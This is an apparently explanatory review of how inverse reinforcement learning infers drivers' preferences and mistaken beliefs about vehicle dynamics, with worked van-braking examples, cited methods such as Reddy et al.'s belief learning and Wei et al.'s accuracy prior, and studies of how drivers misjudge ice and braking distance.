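In the gap example, suppose the only unknown is how much the driver likes the manoeuvre. This rules out the huge adjustments for success and failure, and the error in the estimated liking is 9 times the error in the assumed chance of success. If the true chance is 0.6, an observer who assumes 0.61 misjudges the liking by 0.09, and one who assumes 0.9 misjudges it by 2.7. More data from the same gap does not remove this error. If the unknown is instead the value of getting through, an observer who assumes 0.9 will estimate it as 6.7 instead of 10.

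Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had already proved a more general result of this kind. They confirmed that a tiny error in the model of a person can cause a huge error in the inferred reward, by constructing a hypothetical person whose behaviour differs from the model at exactly the recorded actions. They consider such a person unlikely to exist. They also proved that, under two assumptions, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most proportional to the error in the assumed dynamics.

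The bound on the squared parameter error holds if one set of parameters fits best and the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards by at least a fixed amount, c, as the parameters change. Roughly, the second condition means that once raising a parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action more attractive. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is 2,000/c times the error in the dynamics, which may be too loose to reassure an engineer. Because the bound is on the squared error, halving the error in the dynamics reduces the bound on the parameter error itself by only about 29%.

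Driving models can easily violate these assumptions. In LUCIDGames, a driver's aggressiveness has no effect while the cars are far apart, so the curvature there is zero and the theorem doesn't apply. The same is true of the Intelligent Driver Model in steady following, where either a higher desired speed or a shorter headway can produce the same gap.

The experiments by Hong and colleagues are more encouraging. Their simulated people either underestimated how often their moves on a grid would go astray or misjudged how strongly the engines of a simulated lunar lander would accelerate it. Small errors in the assumed behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward. The team also trained a model to imitate ten people playing the lander game, who tended not to allow properly for gravity. As they moved the observer's model from near-optimal play towards this imitation, the inferred reward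 became more accurate. Some improvement was inevitable, since the observer's model ended up matching the behaviour exactly, but there was no sign of a small mismatch causing a large error. Each experiment had only one unknown reward parameter, such as the position of the landing pad.

Restricting the reward to a short list of preferences can also make it identifiable when it otherwise would not be. Rolland and colleagues show this with a model of a firm choosing how much to invest. Observing two firms under different conditions did not identify an unrestricted reward, but it determined all three weights exactly when the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities. This result assumes that these are the right quantities and that the observer has the correct dynamics for each firm.

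Using few parameters does not by itself make the estimates reliable. The Washington intersection game and the recalibrated Gipps model both had few parameters, yet the game left most drivers' weight on avoiding conflicts undetermined, and the Gipps model gave an implausible braking rate. Neither study deliberately gave the observer wrong dynamics, so neither measures how much wrong dynamics distort the inferred preferences.

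Another advantage of a restricted reward is that a poor fit can reveal an error in the model. Suppose the van driver counts on a 0.6 chance of success at one gap and 0.9 at another, while the observer assumes 0.9 at both. The driver goes 50% of the time at the first gap and 94% at the second. If the observer allows a separate reward for each gap, the model fits both figures exactly. With a single liking for all gaps, the best fit is 72% at both, which matches neither figure. But if the observer overestimates the van's chances by the same amount at every gap, a lower liking explains all the driver's choices. The observer would then need separate evidence about the van, or about what the driver believes it can do, to detect the error.

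## Inferring what the driver believes about the vehicle

A driver who slides off an icy bend may have thought the road was dry, and may be no bolder than other drivers. Most methods would attribute the driver's speed to a preference because they assume that the driver's beliefs about the vehicle are correct.

Dropping that assumption adds far more unknowns than a driver's choices can determine. In the earlier example with 100 states and four actions, the driver's choices supply 300 numbers, but a formula from Rawat and Rust gives 40,301 unknowns, 40,000 of which are the driver's believed probabilities of moving from one state to another. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a proof that it is generally impossible to infer both a person's rewards and the process by which they turn rewards into behaviour, so a method must either assume that process or learn it from other data.

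Observing people whose goals are known can provide such data. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis players choosing where to serve. A server presumably wants to win the game, so economists could infer from the choice of serve what the server believed about the chance of winning, though they also had to limit the form those beliefs could take.

### From known goals to unknown ones

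Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, use the same idea in two stages. They learn a person's beliefs from tasks with known goals, then use those beliefs to infer the person's goals in other tasks.

The rented van can brake at no more than 5 m/s², but its driver expects 8 m/s². We assume that braking is proportional to how far the driver presses the pedal. The driver approaches a red light at 20 m/s and presses the pedal halfway when the stop line is 50 m ahead. The van slows at 2.5 m/s², so it would need 80 m to stop. The observer knows that the driver wants to stop at the line, which requires braking at 4 m/s², so the driver must expect 4 m/s² from pressing the pedal halfway.

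Later, the driver presses the pedal halfway at 10 m/s, with one empty parking space 12.5 m ahead and another 20 m ahead. At 2.5 m/s² the van would stop at the further space, so an observer who assumes that the driver knows the van's brakes will infer that this is the goal. An observer who has learned the driver's beliefs will correctly infer the nearer space. (A real driver would press harder on feeling the van slow too gently, which the example ignores.)

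The observer cannot learn these beliefs by fitting a model to the van's motion, because the motion shows what happened and not what the driver expected. Reddy and colleagues fit them to the person's actions instead, by minimising

−Σ log π(a|s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ(s,a)²

The first term is small if the softmax rule gives the recorded actions high probability. In the second term, δ is the difference between the fitted value of an action, Q(s,a), and the value it would have if the trial beliefs were true. A large ρ forces the fitted values to be consistent with the trial beliefs. Because the goals differ, each task has its own Q, but all tasks share one set of beliefs. The method assumes that people act almost optimally given their beliefs, that those beliefs stay fixed, and that the observer knows the real dynamics.

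### Why one known goal is not enough

If the observer has seen only one task, the fitted beliefs may predict that every action leads to the best next state for that task. A driver who believes that every action leads to the stop line, for example, could reasonably take any of them. These beliefs don't show what the driver thinks the brakes do, so they cannot help the observer infer the driver's next goal.

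Reddy and colleagues' main remedy is to record several tasks. Suppose the van driver also presses the pedal a quarter of the way to stop at a line 100 m ahead, and fully to stop at one 25 m ahead. A driver who thought the van would stop in the right place however hard they pressed would have no reason to press harder for the nearer line. All three stops fit a driver who expects the van to slow at 8 m/s² when the pedal is fully pressed.

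The other remedy is a prior that keeps the believed dynamics close to the real ones:

believed P(s′|s,a) = Σ f(b|s,a) × real P(s′|s,b)

The sum runs over all actions b, and f(b|s,a) is the probability that a person who takes action a expects the result that b really has. The van driver expects pressing the pedal halfway to brake the van as hard as pressing it 80% of the way really does. This prior allows only outcomes that some real action could produce. No pedal position makes the van brake at 8 m/s², so the prior rules out the driver's belief that the full pedal does. It would also rule out a driver's belief that an icy road has the grip of a dry one, which is one of the most important mistakes to detect.

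### Scrambled buttons and missing inertia

Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users moving around a grid of 49 squares. Any square could be the target, which gave 49 possible tasks, and the team recorded 1,000 attempts at each task they used. The users were wrong about what their four buttons did, so a user's "left" button might move them down. The estimates of the users' beliefs became more accurate as the number of tasks increased. They were also more accurate when the buttons were scrambled the same way on every square than when the scrambling varied between squares. The prior improved accuracy when the scrambling was the same everywhere but had mixed effects when it varied.

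Another simulated user had to steer a moving point to a target with arrow keys. The keys controlled acceleration, but the user believed they controlled velocity and that the point had no inertia. The user therefore overshot the target, circled around it or left the area. With 49 tasks, the method recovered both mistaken beliefs.

The team then returned to the grid to infer unknown rewards. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the user understood the buttons, failed to learn the rewards. It succeeded when the team gave it the beliefs learned from known tasks. Estimating beliefs and rewards together worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. These tests show that known goals are valuable when people act sensibly on mistaken beliefs, but the simulated users were designed to act that way.

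### Twelve people landing a spacecraft

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on people by asking 12 participants to play Lunar Lander. The player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags, which are placed at one of nine sites. Each participant played 45 episodes without assistance and 45 with it. The team described the players' beliefs using seven physical parameters, including engine power and game speed. Game speed had by far the largest influence on the results. The players' actions best suited a game that ran more slowly than the real one, with weaker forces, and they often crashed as though they had underestimated gravity.

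The assistance software used these estimated beliefs to work out where the player expected each input to take the craft. It then carried out the action whose real result came closest to that expectation. In the van, the equivalent would be to apply the brakes at 80% when the driver pressed the pedal halfway.

With assistance, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for each). On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. They also took 84 actions a minute instead of 18, and the craft's average speed fell by 30%.

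The players' improvement is only indirect evidence that the estimates of their beliefs were right, because nobody could measure those beliefs directly. A slower craft is probably easier to land whatever the player believes, and the study did not compare the assistance with just slowing the craft down. Slow reactions could also make someone play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may instead know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too demanding. These explanations may predict the same driving but differ in whether they imply that telling a driver about the ice would help.

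The software assisted each player using a model trained on earlier players. A model later trained on that player's own unassisted episodes gave the same result. The study therefore found a misconception that people shared, not differences between individuals. If drivers also share misconceptions, an observing car could learn them in advance, which would help because it rarely sees the same driver brake 45 times.

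### Estimating rewards and beliefs together

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set out to manage without known goals. Their method estimates the agent's rewards, the agent's beliefs about the dynamics and the real dynamics, by maximising

Σ [ log π(a|s; rewards, beliefs) + log P(s′|s,a; real dynamics) ]

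The agent's choices can provide evidence even about places it never visits. If every recorded route goes around a forest, the agent probably either expects poor progress there or dislikes forests.

The method was tested on a grid made from a satellite image. On open ground, a move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise took the agent to one side. In the forest, it succeeded with probability 0.3. The method had to estimate 45 parameters for the dynamics and two for the rewards. It needed fewer recorded routes than two alternative methods to predict the agent's behaviour well, and its estimates also worked better on a second map.

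However, Herman and colleagues set the agent's beliefs equal to the real dynamics in these experiments, so every recorded move was also evidence about what the agent believed. The experiments show that choices can help an observer learn the dynamics from limited data, but not that the method can detect a mistaken belief.

In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) recovered an agent's mistaken beliefs and rewards together by limiting what the agent could be wrong about. Their simulated animal searched for food that appeared and disappeared in two boxes. It understood how the task worked but had some of the numbers wrong. For example, it thought food appeared in one box with probability 0.2 per time step, when the true probability was 0.15. From the animal's actions and the cues it saw, the method recovered these mistaken numbers and the negative rewards the animal assigned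 to travelling and opening a box. A comparable driving model might let the driver be wrong about the friction coefficient μ but not about how friction works.

### How accurate to assume the driver is

In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei and colleagues let the modeller choose how accurate to assume an agent's beliefs are. They look for the rewards and beliefs that maximise the average of

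log π(a|s) + λ log P_b(s′|s,a)

where P_b is the believed probability of what happened next. The first term favours explanations that make the agent's choices probable. The second favours beliefs that would have predicted the real outcomes, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose a van driver neither likes nor dislikes going for a gap, and believes the van has a 0.9 chance of getting through. With the values used earlier, going is worth 8.1 and waiting is worth 5.4, so the driver goes 94% of the time. The van actually gets through in 60% of attempts. An observer who knows the driver's rewards and estimates only the believed chance will get these results:

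| Weight λ | Estimated belief |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.61 |

When λ is tiny, the driver's choices determine the estimate. As λ grows, the estimate approaches the van's true success rate. The usual assumption, that the driver and the observer both know the correct dynamics and only the preferences are hidden, is therefore the limiting case of large λ.

The result changes if the observer also has to estimate how much the driver likes the manoeuvre. A belief of 0.9 with no liking explains the driver's choices exactly as well as a belief of 0.6 with a liking of 2.7. Wei and colleagues warn about this ambiguity between optimistic beliefs and high rewards. In the example, any λ above zero makes the observer choose 0.6. The prior therefore gives a single answer, but that answer is right only if the driver's beliefs are accurate. If the driver is overconfident,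 the observer wrongly concludes that they enjoy squeezing through gaps.

Wei and colleagues tested three values of λ on a grid of 25 squares, where an agent travelled to a goal in one corner. They expressed the rewards as shares adding up to 1, and the goal's true share was 1. With λ at 0.001, the method gave the goal a share of only 0.21 and assigned high rewards to squares far from it. The fitted beliefs also included impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal. With λ at 0.5 and 10, the goal's share rose to 0.43 and 0.41, and the beliefs included fewer impossible moves. Since the agent understood the grid, assuming accurate beliefs was bound to help. They leave the choice of a prior for biased human demonstrators to future work.

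Even a very large λ forces the beliefs to be accurate only in situations that the recordings cover. Elsewhere, the method tends towards worst-case dynamics, in which departing from the recorded behaviour turns out badly. This is useful for a robot that learns from an expert, because it discourages the robot from trying things the expert never did, but it is less suitable for describing a driver. If a driver never overtakes in the recordings, the fitted beliefs may imply that the driver expects overtaking to go very badly, when the driver may have had no reason to overtake.

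### A test on recorded traffic

In *An Active Inference Model of Car Following*, Wei, McDonald and colleagues (2023) applied the same kind of prior to real drivers. In active inference, a driver has beliefs about how traffic will develop and acts to reach preferred situations while reducing uncertainty. The team fitted the model to 1,254 recordings of highway traffic in China, which averaged 14 seconds each. They note that without this prior, their fitting procedure cannot distinguish a driver who wants a small gap from one who believes the gap is about to grow.

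A weight of 1 for the accuracy of the beliefs was chosen over 0.2 and 4 as the best compromise between realistic beliefs and good predictions of the drivers' actions. In the fitted model, drivers prefer a gap of about 18 m and no difference in speed. The model predicted drivers' accelerations better than the Intelligent Driver Model, including on the opposite side of the road, where traffic was faster and less dense. In simulated driving, however, some fitted versions ran into the car ahead, which the Intelligent Driver Model never did.

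Better predictions do not establish that drivers want 18 m, because a different weight could have attributed more of their behaviour to beliefs and less to preferences. A single model was also fitted to all the drivers together, so the results cannot show which drivers were mistaken about the traffic.

*Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) applies the same framework to emergencies. The paper compares its model with earlier findings on how people respond when the car ahead brakes suddenly, an oncoming car cuts across, or a car turns into their path without yielding. The model is designed to reproduce people's manoeuvres, reaction times and collision rates, not to infer what a particular driver believes about their tyres.

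### What drivers misjudge

A driver can misjudge grip more badly than any other property of the vehicle without noticing. In *Analysis of the Impact of Invisible Road Icing on Selected Parameters*, a minibus took an average of 46.4 m to brake on a thin layer of black ice and 12.4 m on dry asphalt. A driver who did not see the ice would expect the shorter distance. The distance on wet asphalt without puddles was 11.1 m, so a road that looks slippery may have nearly normal grip.

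Recorded speeds do not show how much grip drivers think they have. *Modelling speed behaviour in rural highways* studied a very cold region and estimated an average desired speed of 113 km/h at night on wet pavement in slight snow. The highest average in the comparison, on dry pavement, was only 115 km/h. The paper suggests that local drivers are used to winter conditions. They may have judged the grip correctly and known they could handle it, or they may have overestimated it.

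Drivers also misjudge braking. *Effects of main actor, outcome and affect on biased braking speed judgments* (Svenson, Eriksson and colleagues, 2012) confirmed with US participants that people overestimate how quickly they could slow down when they are speeding. A survey of more than 10,000 drivers, reported in The AA's *Drivers overestimate stopping distances*, seems to contradict this. Drivers estimated the braking distance at 20 mph as 25 m, while the UK's Highway Code gives 6 m. At 70 mph they estimated 72 m, close to the official 75 m.

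The two findings are compatible if people underestimate how quickly braking distance grows with speed. Between 20 and 70 mph, the official distance grows by a factor of 12.5, roughly with the square of the speed, but the drivers' estimates grew by a factor of only 2.9. *Different heuristics and same bias* (Svenson, Gonzalez and Eriksson, 2018) found the same kind of underestimate for stopping distance. An observer should therefore not assume that drivers are equally optimistic about their brakes at every speed. It is unclear how well these answers reflect the beliefs people use while driving, since someone may brake well without being able to state the distance in metres.

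Another car's acceleration is hard to judge too. *A binary acceleration signal reduces overestimation in pedestrians’ visual time-to-collision estimation* found that pedestrians treated an accelerating vehicle as if its speed were constant. Suppose a car is 50 m away, travelling at 10 m/s and accelerating at 2 m/s². Someone who ignores the acceleration expects it in 5 seconds, but it arrives in about 3.7. A driver who needs 4 seconds to cross would think they had a second to spare but would be 0.3 seconds short. If drivers make the same mistake as pedestrians, an observer who uses the true arrival time will mistake this error for a high tolerance of risk.

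### Beliefs that change with practice

Some of these beliefs improve quickly. For the simulator study *Drivers' decision-making when attempting to cross an intersection*, participants practised braking and accelerating in an unfamiliar virtual car, in sets of 12 trials, until they succeeded in at least 8 of the 12. The groups needed an average of 1.1 to 2.3 sets for maximum braking and 3.0 to 3.5 for maximum acceleration. Professional racing drivers interviewed for *Accelerating Autonomy* (2024) can usually find a car's limit within the first few turns by deliberately shifting its weight. According to the same paper, grip can be estimated accurately only at the limit, which ordinary drivers seldom reach.

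Other mistakes persist even when people receive feedback or correct information. In *Trial-by-trial feedback fails to improve the consideration of acceleration*, participants estimated when an approaching vehicle would arrive and learned after every trial how far off they were. They responded by lowering all their estimates, including those for vehicles at constant speed, instead of taking acceleration into account. Stockholm University's *Mental models of driving and speed* reports that telling people the braking distances at different speeds did not correct their optimism about braking.

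A single λ for all of a driver's beliefs is therefore hard to justify. It would be more reasonable to weight accuracy heavily for beliefs that drivers test every day, such as how the car responds to gentle braking, and less heavily for beliefs about emergency braking, hidden ice or another car's acceleration. The experiments described here don't test this, and none of them recovers an individual driver's belief about grip from a trajectory on a real road.

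The method of Reddy and colleagues also has difficulty with drivers who learn quickly. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that it, like several others, assumes that how a person acts stays fixed. Suppose the van driver realises after the first red light how weak the brakes are. At the next light, again at 20 m/s and 50 m from the line, the driver presses the pedal 80% of the way and stops in the right place. An observer who still thinks the driver expects 8 m/s² from the full pedal will calculate that the driver wanted to stop after 31 m, and conclude that they now like to leave 19 m in front of the line.
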